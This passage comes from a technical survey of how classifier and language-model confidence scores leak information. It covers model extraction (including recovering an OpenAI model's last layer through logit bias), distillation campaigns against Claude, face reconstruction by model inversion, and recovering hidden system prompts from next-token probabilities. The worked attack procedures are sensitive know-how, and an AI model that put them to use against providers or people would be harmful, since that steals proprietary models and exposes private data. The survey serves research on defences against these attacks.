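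Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, prove that every search method that relies only on comparisons chooses the same points after a strictly increasing transform of the scores. The first pair of points the method compares doesn't depend on any scores. The transform leaves the result of that comparison unchanged, so the method chooses the same next point, gets the same result again, and so on to the end. If the method makes random choices, the runs with and without the transform match as long as those choices are the same. Scheinberg and Xiong also prove a converse, that if two scoring functions agree on every comparison, one must be a strictly increasing function of the other.

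Many established search methods use only the order of the scores, not their numerical values, so monotone rescaling does not affect them. The Nelder–Mead method keeps a small set of points, ranks them, and uses the ranking to decide where to try next. The stochastic three-point method picks a random direction, compares the current point with one a step forward and one a step back, and moves to the best of the three.

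Temperature scaling is again a special case because, with three or more classes, it can change how inputs rank by fox score. An attacker who tries to raise the served fox score may therefore follow a different path than they would with the unscaled score. They can avoid this by raising the ratio of the fox score to the highest other score instead, because the temperature can't change how inputs rank by that ratio.

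### How many queries it takes

The first case is a search along a single line, where the score rises to one peak and then falls. The attacker compares two points inside the range and discards the end beyond the lower-scoring one, since the peak can't be there. If the points are well chosen, the attacker can reuse one of them, so each further query cuts the range to about 62% of its length. Twenty cuts reduce it to less than a ten-thousandth of its original length.

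An image has thousands of adjustable values, so the attacker also needs to know which direction raises the score fastest. With exact scores, they can change each of the d values slightly in turn and measure the effect, which takes d + 1 queries. With comparisons, they learn only whether each small step raised or lowered the score. Scheinberg and Xiong's method uses these results to find d − 1 directions along which the score barely changes, then takes the direction at right angles to all of them as the steepest. Up to a constant factor, this takes d log(d/ε) comparisons, where ε is the permitted error in the direction. Scheinberg and Xiong also prove that no method can use fewer than about d log(1/ε), again up to a constant factor.

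For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072. Exact scores would give the direction in 3,073 queries. With ε = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, the formula for comparisons gives about 56,000, before the constant factor. This is considerably more, but the number grows only slightly faster than the size of the image.

The number of comparisons needed for the whole search grows roughly as d(D/ε)², where D is the distance from the starting point to the best point and ε is now the permitted error in the final result. Halving that error takes about four times as many comparisons. If an API returns scores, the attacker can compare each new score with all the earlier ones, so a thousand queries provide 499,500 comparisons.

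Noise removes much of the advantage of seeing values rather than only their order. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies searches in which random noise affects every measurement, so comparisons between close values are often wrong. For a class of smooth functions with a single optimum, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of queries, whether the searcher sees the noisy values or only which of two is larger. Comparisons may still give a larger error for the same number of queries, because the error guaranteed for the paper's comparison method can be about d times the theoretical minimum, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of variables.

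These guarantees assume a score function without many peaks or flat areas, but a classifier's scores usually have both. An attacker can get stuck on a low peak, although this can happen with exact scores too. Losing the magnitudes can also slow the search. Scheinberg and Xiong note that some search methods have reasonable guarantees only because they check how much each step improves the score. Versions that use only comparisons can take exponentially long in the worst case.

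### What order leaves out

Order doesn't show how far apart two scores are. Served scores of 0.98 and 0.94 could come from clean scores of 0.99 and 0.97, or from 0.60 and 0.55 under a different transform. An attacker who wants a copy of the model that gives the same confidence scores has to find out which pair is correct. Attacks that solve equations for the model's parameters also need the clean scores, because comparing two scores gives only an inequality. Some membership attacks compare each record's score with the scores that the attacker's own models give it. These attacks also depend on the scale, because the transform changes only the provider's score.

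Other attacks need only a small adjustment. If an attacker estimates a slope from served scores, the chain rule shows what they get:

slope of g(s) = g′(s) × slope of s

Where g′(s) is positive, the gradient of the transformed score points in the same direction as the gradient of the original score and differs only in steepness. For example, squaring the score multiplies the slope by 1.8 where the score is 0.9 and by 0.2 where it is 0.1. The attacker can ignore the measured steepness and choose the length of each step separately.

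Rounding can make this harder. If a fox score rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011, both squares round to 0.000001 at six decimals, so the attacker has to try larger steps or start from an image with a higher score, either of which can take more queries.

An increasing transform can also change which record has the higher average score. Suppose an attacker tests two records, sending two versions of each. One record scores 0.99 and 0.10, and the other scores 0.60 both times. The second has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.545, but if the scores are squared, the first does, 0.495 against 0.36. With an odd number of versions, the attacker can use the median instead, because an increasing transform doesn't change which score is in the middle.

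Discarding magnitudes can even improve an attack. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model on many short stretches of a text and counts how often the reference model has the larger prediction error. Counting gave an average AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.728 for averaging the sizes of the differences. Fine-tuning makes a few words far easier to predict, whether or not the text was in the fine-tuning data. These words can distort the average but have little effect on the count.

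Rescaling can disrupt this attack, however. Chen and colleagues add up the errors within each stretch before comparing the totals, so a provider that rescaled only its own model's probabilities could change which total is larger. The attacker would then have to estimate the transform first.

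## Copying a model from its scores

The simplest classifiers have so few parameters that an attacker who sees exact scores can calculate all of them. For larger models, the attacker usually trains a copy on the scores instead.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a classifier with two classes and one weight per input feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a score for the first class:

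s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of d feature values, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of their products. The log-odds of a score, the logarithm of s divided by 1 − s, reverses this formula:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w·x + b

Each answer therefore gives the attacker a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. The attacker can solve for them with d + 1 queries if none of the equations follows from the others.

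Suppose that w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know this sends three inputs:

| Query | Score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b from the second and third equations gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker now has the original model and can calculate its score for any input without paying for another query.

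If the API squares its scores, it returns 0.387, 0.854 and 0.143. The attacker takes square roots and continues as before. Without that step, they would get w = (2.22, −1.34) and b = −0.46, and the copy would put (0, 0) in the wrong class.

An unknown temperature does even less to prevent copying. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds to 0.25, 1.25 and −0.25, so the attacker finds w/T = (1, −0.5) and b/T = 0.25. The model chooses the first class whenever w·x + b is positive, and dividing by a positive T doesn't change the sign. The copy therefore makes the same decisions as the original, and its scores match the ones the API serves. The attacker needs T only to recover the clean scores.

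Rounding the scores causes errors in the copy. To one decimal, the scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, which give roughly w = (1.79, −0.81) and b = 0.41. The copy still agrees with the original except near the boundary between the classes. At (1, 2.6), for example, the original's log-odds are −0.1 and the copy's are 0.09, so they choose different classes. The attacker can reduce such errors with more queries. A served score of 0.6 means the log-odds lie between 0.20 and 0.62, and combining many such ranges narrows down the parameters.

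Returning only the label is the coarsest kind of rounding, but it still reveals the boundary. The attacker moves along a line until the label changes, which happens where w·x + b = 0. In the example, the label changes at (−0.25, 0) and at (0, 0.5), so b = 0.25w₁ and b = −0.5w₂. This gives w₁, w₂ and b in the ratio 2 : −1 : 0.5. The scale remains unknown, as it did with the temperature, but the copy makes the same decisions as the original. The main difference is that this attack takes more queries, perhaps 20 for each point on the boundary.

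### Attacks on commercial services

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested equation-solving at a time when Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores. The attack took 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy logistic regressions that they had trained on public datasets. The copies chose the same class as the original on every test input, and their probabilities differed from the original's by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training on more records doesn't make a model harder to copy.

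They then attacked Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost $0.07. Copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. It took more queries because Amazon had sorted the numerical features into bins, and the attackers had to find the edges of the bins before they could write down the equations. Both copies matched the originals on all tested inputs.

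The BigML model was a decision tree, which has no such equations to solve. It sends each input through a series of questions to one of several endpoints, called leaves, and all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and score. The attackers used this pair to identify the leaf. They worked out the questions by changing one feature at a time and seeing when the pair changed. They reconstructed a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves exactly, using 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when they also used queries with missing features, which BigML accepted. The attack depends only on whether two scores are the same, so an invertible transform wouldn't affect it, even if the attacker never undid the transform.

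Tramèr and colleagues also tested rounding. On softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for more than two classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still much more accurate than copies made from labels with the same number of queries. Decision trees were more sensitive, because rounding can give two leaves the same score. For four of the six classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. For the other two, rounding had no effect until it left only two decimals.

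For softmax regression, the paper treats the equations as non-linear and solves them by numerical optimisation. On a model with five classes, 105 features and 530 parameters, 530 queries gave a perfect match on the test inputs, and 265 gave 99.96% agreement. In principle, 106 queries would be enough for an attacker with precise scores, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class scores is linear in the differences between the two classes' parameters, and those differences determine every softmax score.

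### Training a copy on the scores

A neural network has many more parameters, in layers that make the equations much harder to solve. The usual attack is distillation, in which the attacker sends a large set of inputs, records the scores, and trains the copy to reproduce them. *MISLEADER*, a defence against copying, includes an attack of this kind among its tests. As *MISLEADER* (2025) explains, that attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

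KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K)

For a given input, p is the confidence vector from the API and q is the copy's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Training lowers this number by changing the copy's logits. The best direction for a small change is p_i − q_i for each class i, so the copy raises a logit when its score is too low and lowers it when its score is too high. With only a label, the attacker has to use 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all the others in place of p. Suppose that the copy currently gives the fox photograph scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

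| | Fox | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| API's score | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Copy's score | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Correction from the scores | +0.244 | −0.086 | −0.158 |
| Correction from the label alone | +0.400 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

Training on the label pushes the dog and cat scores down equally. The original's scores are higher for dog than for cat on this photograph, which helps the copy learn which features the original uses to recognise both animals. One fox photograph therefore gives the copy information about three classes. Training on the label would also keep pushing the copy's fox score towards 1, even after it passed 0.844.

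Researchers call this information about similarities between classes "dark knowledge". Wang and colleagues say that a copy trained with it needs far fewer examples than one trained on labels. *ADS-C* cites an experiment by Furlanello and colleagues in which destroying the pattern among the other classes removed most of the benefit of distillation.

The smaller probabilities are often too small to affect the KL divergence much. Attackers can compensate by applying a temperature above 1 to both models' scores during training. At a temperature of 4, the fox photograph's scores become 0.481, 0.292 and 0.227. Attackers can apply this temperature to the served scores without the provider's help.

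The choice of inputs also matters. One method that *MISLEADER* describes, Knockoff Nets, sends images from a related dataset, while others train a generator to invent inputs. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) compares six methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with 5,000 queries each and full access to the scores. The paper's own method produced a copy with 88.8% accuracy, against 93.9% for the original. The other five reached between 10.7% and 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. According to the paper, the generators those methods rely on produced only noise with so few queries, so even full scores helped them little.

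### How many queries the scores save

The 2016 experiments provide a direct comparison between scores and labels. The figures are averages over several datasets:

| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41, for a perfect match | 827, for over 99% agreement |
| Softmax regression | 260, for a perfect match | 26,000, for over 99.9% agreement |
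| Small neural network | 5,410, for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200, for 99.2% agreement |

With scores, the attacker needed 20 to 100 times fewer queries and made more faithful copies. The neural networks had a single hidden layer of 20 units, and the attacker knew their structure. The factor could be very different for a modern network with millions of parameters, where the attacker aims for a similar model rather than a near-perfect match.

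A factor of 20 can decide whether copying a model is worthwhile. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying their neural networks from labels would save money over paying for predictions. Someone who wants to evade a fraud detector has more to gain and might accept the higher cost.

### Recovering a language model's last layer

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next. Meta's LLaMA models have 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. APIs that return scores for these models usually give log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) for the few most likely tokens.

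Researchers had already recovered nearly all the parameters of some small neural networks, but those attacks measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and nobody can change a word by a thousandth. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, aimed for the last layer alone. This layer takes a list of h internal numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to produce one logit per token:

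logits = W × hidden state

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA calculates all 32,000 logits in each answer from only h = 4,096 numbers. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 sufficiently different answers, every further answer is a weighted sum of those. In a toy model with five tokens and h = 2, this happens from the third answer on. The attacker can therefore find h by counting how many answers are independent of one another.

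Rounding errors make every real answer look slightly independent of the others, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the answers vary in each independent direction. In a test on an open model with h = 2,048, this variation dropped sharply after direction 2,047, so the estimate of h was one too low.

The same calculation gives the matrix W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. Queries can't remove that uncertainty completely, because a model with a different W and compensating changes in its earlier layers would give identical answers. A secret temperature wouldn't stop the attack, because dividing all the logits by the same number leaves h unchanged and only rescales W.

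No production API was known to return all the logits, but OpenAI's returned the five highest log-probabilities and let customers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose. The attacker adds a large bias B to an unlikely token i, which lifts it into the top five alongside the token R that would normally come first. Softmax shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount, so their difference reveals the gap between the original logits:

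z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Here z is an original logit and y is a returned log-probability. If B is 20 and the API returns 0 for token i and −13 for R, token i's original logit was 7 lower than R's. Each query can measure four tokens this way, and the attacker repeats this until they have enough logits for enough different prompts.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two of its models, ada (h = 1,024) for $4 and babbage (h = 2,048) for $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they extracted only h, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both values. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which reports the same discovery made independently, estimates that h was about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

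Recovering the last layer copies only a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, that layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. But the attack showed that the scores of a commercial language model could reveal some of its parameters almost exactly.

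The attack would still have worked if the API had hidden the log-probabilities. If an API returns only the most likely token but still accepts biases, the attacker can increase a token's bias until the API returns it instead of the usual token. The bias at that point equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned log-probabilities.

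### What providers changed

The researchers told the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google limited customers' ability to use biases and log-probabilities together, and OpenAI then did the same on 3 March 2024. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user noticed that a bias still influenced which words the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities. Attackers could therefore no longer use biases to measure unlikely tokens directly. Anthropic's API had never accepted biases, so it was not vulnerable.

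By 2026, major providers had restricted log-probabilities further. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't get log-probabilities from those two. Anthropic lets developers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's API, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and biases.

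In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users of Gemini 3 and 3.1 later began to receive an error message, which one of them posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In another thread on the same developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, someone told J_Kvt that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

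Neither OpenAI's guide nor the forum reply gives a reason for these restrictions, so we can't conclude that the companies were worried about copying. The restrictions do limit what honest customers can do. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using log-probabilities as a simple confidence signal for classification, which is impossible with a model that doesn't return them.

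### Copying without scores

A provider that withholds every score still has to return a label, and an attacker can train a copy on those labels. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only labels to extract neural networks with four or six hidden layers, each 16 units wide. The copies chose the same label as the originals on more than 98% of inputs. These networks are tiny by modern standards, but the result shows that an attacker can make more than a rough copy from labels alone.

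A chatbot's reply provides much more training data than a single label, because every token is a label for the text before it. A reply of 500 tokens provides 500 training examples. Language models also often pick each token at random according to its probability, so an attacker who trains on many such tokens is, on average, training on the probabilities themselves. If a model continues a sentence with "fox" 84% of the time and "dog" 11% of the time, a copy trained on enough continuations will learn those proportions. A classifier that always returns its top label doesn't reveal its probabilities in this way.

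The campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026 relied on text. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says all three targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including coding and software tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, places the accusations in a long-running debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Anthropic identified the companies through account data and other technical evidence, but it doesn't measure how much the campaigns improved their models.

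The attackers also asked for information that a short answer would leave out. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished response. In other prompts, attackers had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide the training of another model. Those grades are a kind of score, but they arrive as ordinary text, so a provider can't withhold them by removing a field from its API.

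## Reconstructing inputs and training data from scores

Attackers can use a classifier's confidence scores to recover its data as well as to copy the classifier. Model inversion attacks use the scores to reconstruct either a particular input or a typical member of a class.

### One photograph or a typical face

Some websites rate people's faces, and users post the scores for fun. An attacker who sees a user's scores might try to reconstruct the photograph that was rated. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) call this data reconstruction in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*. They also describe training class inference, where the attacker knows only that a classifier can recognise a certain person and tries to produce a recognisable picture of them.

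In data reconstruction, the attacker has only one confidence vector for the photograph and can't request another, so they have no other vectors to help them fill in what the provider removed. In training class inference, they can combine thousands of confidence vectors, but the resulting picture need not match any photograph in the training data. How much the picture reveals depends on the classes. If each class is one person, it can identify that person, but a picture of a typical fox reveals little about any particular photograph of a fox.

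### Climbing towards a face

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, produced typical faces by changing an image to raise the classifier's score for one person. The attack starts from a blank image and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the score. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeats both steps up to 5,000 times or until the score stops improving.

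They tested the attack on classifiers that recognised 40 people, and asked online workers to pick the reconstructed person from five photographs or say that the person was absent. For softmax regression, the simplest classifier, the workers were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. Reconstructions from two neural networks with hidden layers were blurrier, and workers did worse with them.

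The attacker in these tests had white-box access, so they could use the model's parameters to calculate the effect of each pixel. An API user has to estimate these effects by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per step for an image of 10,304 pixels. The estimates produced reconstructions that looked the same as the white-box ones on softmax regression, but a single reconstruction would have taken 50 to 80 days on the other two networks.

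Fredrikson and colleagues then tested the black-box attack on rounded scores. It still produced an image when they rounded to the nearest 0.05, but only a blank when they rounded to the nearest 0.1. This is probably because, with 40 classes, a blank image scores around 0.025 for each person. That score rounds to zero, and still does after a small change to any pixel, so the attacker can't tell which changes raise it. The researchers called rounding a simple but effective countermeasure, though they did not test an attack adapted to it.

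### Rounded match scores in biometrics

Biometric researchers had discussed the same defence more than a decade earlier. A face-recognition system stores a template, which is a compact description of a person's face, and compares new photographs with it to produce a match score. Many vendors claimed that nobody could turn a template back into a picture. Adler (2003) reconstructed a picture using only match scores, by repeatedly adding a small amount of a standard face pattern to an image and keeping the changes that raised the score. Encrypting the template would not have prevented this, because the attack does not require access to it.

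In 2001, the BioAPI consortium, which published a specification for biometric software, recommended that systems quantize their match scores. Small changes to an image would then usually leave the score unchanged, so an attacker would not know which changes to keep. *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) presents an attack that works despite quantization.

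Suppose a system rounds scores down to whole numbers, and the attacker's current image has a true score of 7.4. A change that raises it to 7.45 has no visible effect because the system still returns 7. The attacker therefore adds noise to one quarter of the image until the returned score just drops to 6, which means the true score is slightly below 7. They try small changes in the opposite quarter. A change that adds 0.05 now lifts the returned score back to 7, so the attacker knows it helps. They remove the noise, keep the change and start again with another part of the image.

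Adler tested this on commercial face-recognition software with five target images. Each reconstruction took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on a 2004 desktop computer. In one example, the estimated probability that the image and the template showed the same person rose from 23% to 99.8% with practically unrounded scores and to 97.8% with the coarsest rounding. Coarse rounding reduced the damage, since the resulting image would not have fooled a system that wrongly accepts only 1% of strangers, but it also made the scores less useful to honest customers. Adler expected that the attack could be improved.

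Adler's attack casts doubt on the 2015 result. It starts with the best-matching face from a collection rather than a blank image, so the initial score is more likely to be high enough for the attacker to push it across a rounding threshold. An attacker could try starting the same way against a classifier that rounds to the nearest 0.1.

### Training a network to run the classifier backwards

Yang and colleagues reconstruct the photograph behind a confidence vector by training a second neural network that takes scores as input and produces an image. The attacker first collects photographs of faces, for example from the internet, then sends each one to the API and records the scores. The second network learns to reconstruct each photograph from its scores. The attacker can then give it the victim's confidence vector and get an estimate of the photograph in one step. The collected faces don't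 need to include anyone from the classifier's training data.

Yang and colleagues take the logarithm of each score and add a constant before passing it to the second network. Most scores in a long confidence vector are close to zero, and a network can easily fail to distinguish 0.0001 from 0.000001. Their logarithms, −9.2 and −13.8, are much further apart. Taking logarithms also undoes softmax.

The attacker doesn't need to know whether the provider applies a temperature. The second network trains on served scores paired with known images, so it learns to undo any temperature as part of mapping scores back to images. The same is true of any other invertible transform, although a complicated one might take more training.

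Merging scores limits the attack. If the network is trained to minimise squared differences between pixels, its best output for a confidence vector is the average of all the images that could have led to that vector. When rounding gives a hundred different faces the same vector, that output is a blur of all of them. An invertible transform doesn't change which faces share a vector, so it doesn't add to the blur.

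The attacker often sees only part of the vector, because a service with thousands of classes may return only the top five or ten scores. A second network trained on full vectors performs badly when most of the scores are missing. Yang and colleagues solve this by truncating the training vectors in the same way, so that the network learns to use the scores that remain. In one example, they reconstructed recognisable faces from the highest fifth of the scores.

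### Searching among realistic faces

Adjusting pixels directly rarely works on large modern networks, because many unrecognizable images also get high scores. *The Secret Revealer* (2020), which introduced generative model inversion, addresses this with a generator, a network trained on public photographs that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image of a face. The attacker searches for the latent vector whose image gets the highest score for the target person.

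Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, carry out this search in three stages:

1. They generate about 2,000 random faces and keep the 200 with the highest scores for the target.
2. They use the classifier's parameters to adjust each latent vector step by step, so that the image fits the target better.
3. They crop and resize each result in 100 random ways, and keep the 50 images with the highest average scores. Images that got a high score by accident tend to lose it when cropped.

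Researchers usually measure success by training a separate classifier on the same people and counting how often it recognises the target in the reconstruction. This share, called the attack accuracy, was 94% against one classifier of actors' faces, and still 75% when the generator had learned only from faces in works of art. The attack requires white-box access, and Struppek and colleagues left open whether such attacks would work without it. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024), Zhou, Ye and colleagues therefore consider training a second network more practical against an API.

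### What happened when researchers changed the temperature

A search of this kind can fail even though the scores still contain the information it needs. Zhang, Lan and colleagues, in *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026), changed the temperature of face classifiers and then ran Struppek and colleagues' attack on them. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so the classifiers were exactly as accurate as before. The confidence column gives the average top score for faces of people the classifier had never seen:

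| Classifier | Temperature | Confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Unchanged | 0.38 | 90% |
| Regular, sharpened | Below 1 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Defended | 4 | 0.90 | 29% |
| Defended, softened | 35 | 0.37 | 84% |

The defended classifier had been trained to resist inversion. One such training method is negative label smoothing, which uses target scores slightly above 1 for the correct class and slightly below 0 for the others, making the classifier extremely confident.

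The paper's introduction gives the defended classifier's starting figure as 24%, but 29% is more reliable because it comes from the description of the experiment itself, which states the temperature. It also fits the paper's other results better. On the type of network where an undefended classifier gave 90%, one with negative label smoothing gave 31% at its normal temperature.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to what they call premature saturation. The search starts from random faces that the classifier wasn't trained on. A regular classifier gives these faces low scores for the target, and the score rises as the image grows more like the target. An overconfident classifier may give one of these faces a score close to 1 from the start. The score then has little room to rise, so it gives the search little guidance for changing the image further, and the search ends with the wrong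 face.

The fox example shows how sharpening can cause this. With cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, the signal for raising the fox logit is 1 minus the fox score, divided by the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the fox score from 0.844 to 0.99995 and reduces the signal from 0.156 to about 0.0002.

However, Struppek and colleagues designed their attack to avoid this problem. It divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values before measuring the error, and it doesn't use cross-entropy. The fox example's logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At a temperature of 0.2, the logits are 15, 5 and 0, which also become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The temperature cancels out, so it shouldn't affect the second stage of the attack.

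Zhang and colleagues report using this error measure, so temperature could affect only the first and third stages, where the attack selects images by their softmax scores. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, leaving out the final selection reduced attack accuracy from 94% to 80%, and leaving out the initial selection reduced it to 90%. Poor selection therefore seems unlikely to explain a drop from 90% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that temperature can change the result of an attack, but it is weaker evidence for premature saturation than it first appears.

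Zhang and colleagues also report no test in which the attacker removes the division by the temperature, which white-box access would have allowed. By the simulation argument, the attack would then have run exactly as it did on the regular classifier, with the same 90% accuracy. Sharpening removed no information, so its apparent protection depended on the attacker leaving it in place.

An attacker could also have softened the defended classifier without the provider's help, and an API user can do so if they receive the full confidence vector with enough digits. The 84% is therefore a better estimate of what that classifier leaks than the 29%. Even after softening, attack accuracy was a little lower than for the regular classifier, so overconfidence was probably not the defence's only effect.

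### Other defences that misled the search

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), which studied negative label smoothing, tested a different error measure for the attack, but the search directions were still unstable from one step to the next. Smith and colleagues changed the error measure and made the steps ten times larger. On a dataset of actors' faces, attack accuracy against a classifier with negative label smoothing rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The classifier was the same in both tests, so the information must already have been there. On a second dataset, accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. That classifier may leak less, or the attack may need a different change.

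Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels, worked better than overconfidence in Zhang and colleagues' tests, reducing attack accuracy from 86% to 11% without making the classifier more confident about strangers. But when Smith and colleagues adapted the attack to a classifier trained with Mixup, using the same dataset and type of network, accuracy rose from 49% to 91%. The two teams trained their classifiers differently, so accuracy might stay at 11% against Zhang and colleagues' classifier even with an adapted attack, but nobody should rely on that without testing it.

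Overconfidence also harms honest customers. A building's entry system, for example, should reject strangers, usually by requiring a minimum score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of negative label smoothing, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of known people also accepted 98% of strangers, compared with 19% for the regular classifier.

### Inversion from labels alone

Yang and colleagues' method for producing a typical member of a class uses only the predicted labels, not the exact scores. They replace each confidence vector with one that has 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all the others, so the method should also work on an API that returns only labels. The second network learns roughly the average of the collected faces that the classifier assigns to each person. Even if these faces all belong to strangers, the classifier assigned them to the target because they have something in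 common with that person.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, try to estimate the missing scores. They collect pictures of the target person, add random noise to them, and count how often the classifier gets the label wrong. If it makes few mistakes, the pictures are probably far from the boundary between this class and the others, which usually goes with a high score. For a flat boundary, the distance is

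d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 16%, the distance is about 0.5. The attacker then trains a simple logistic regression of their own to convert distances into scores. If its weights have a combined length of 3, the log-odds are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. With ten classes, the attacker divides the remaining 0.18 equally among the other nine, giving each 0.02. Finally, they train a second network to turn these estimated vectors into images.

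Ye and colleagues report reconstructing recognisable faces even when the attacker had only side views of the people. But the attacker must already have those pictures, and the second network trains on them, so some of the likeness may come from the pictures rather than the classifier. The estimated vector also contains only the label and one approximate score, without the original pattern of scores across the other classes.

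Biometric systems that return only "accept" or "reject" reveal even less per query. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) still recovers templates almost exactly from these answers, then uses a generative model to turn them into face images. The attacker must be able to submit enough templates of their own choice, so a provider could make the attack much harder by limiting attempts.

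### Recovering hidden prompts

Model inversion also applies to language models. Developers often place instructions before the user's message and keep them secret. These instructions affect the probability of every possible next token, including tokens the model doesn't choose. For example, an instruction to recommend a particular airline may raise the probability of the airline's name even in a reply that never mentions it.

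In 2023, researchers showed that a second language model could often reconstruct much of a hidden prompt from the first model's next-token probabilities. They trained the second model on known prompts paired with the probabilities each one produced, much as Yang and colleagues trained a network to turn scores into images. A 2025 method improved on this by using the probabilities from several consecutive tokens, and it recovered considerably more prompts word for word. It compressed the probabilities without losing information by using the fact that all the logits are computed from a short hidden state, which the last-layer attack also exploits.

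As with images, a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this attack. Returning only a few probabilities makes the attack harder, unless customers can use biases to measure the rest.

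## Telling whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and only has to decide whether it was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues define the task as a game. A referee trains a model on randomly chosen records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records or a new one from the same source. The attacker also gets the record's correct label and can query the model before answering. Random guessing is right half the time.

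### Why training records get higher scores

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on the training records. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the score for the correct class. Raising the fox photograph's score from 0.844 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.17 to 0.01. Training therefore directly pushes up the score of each record in the training data. The score of a new fox photograph rises only if what the model learned from other foxes also applies to it.

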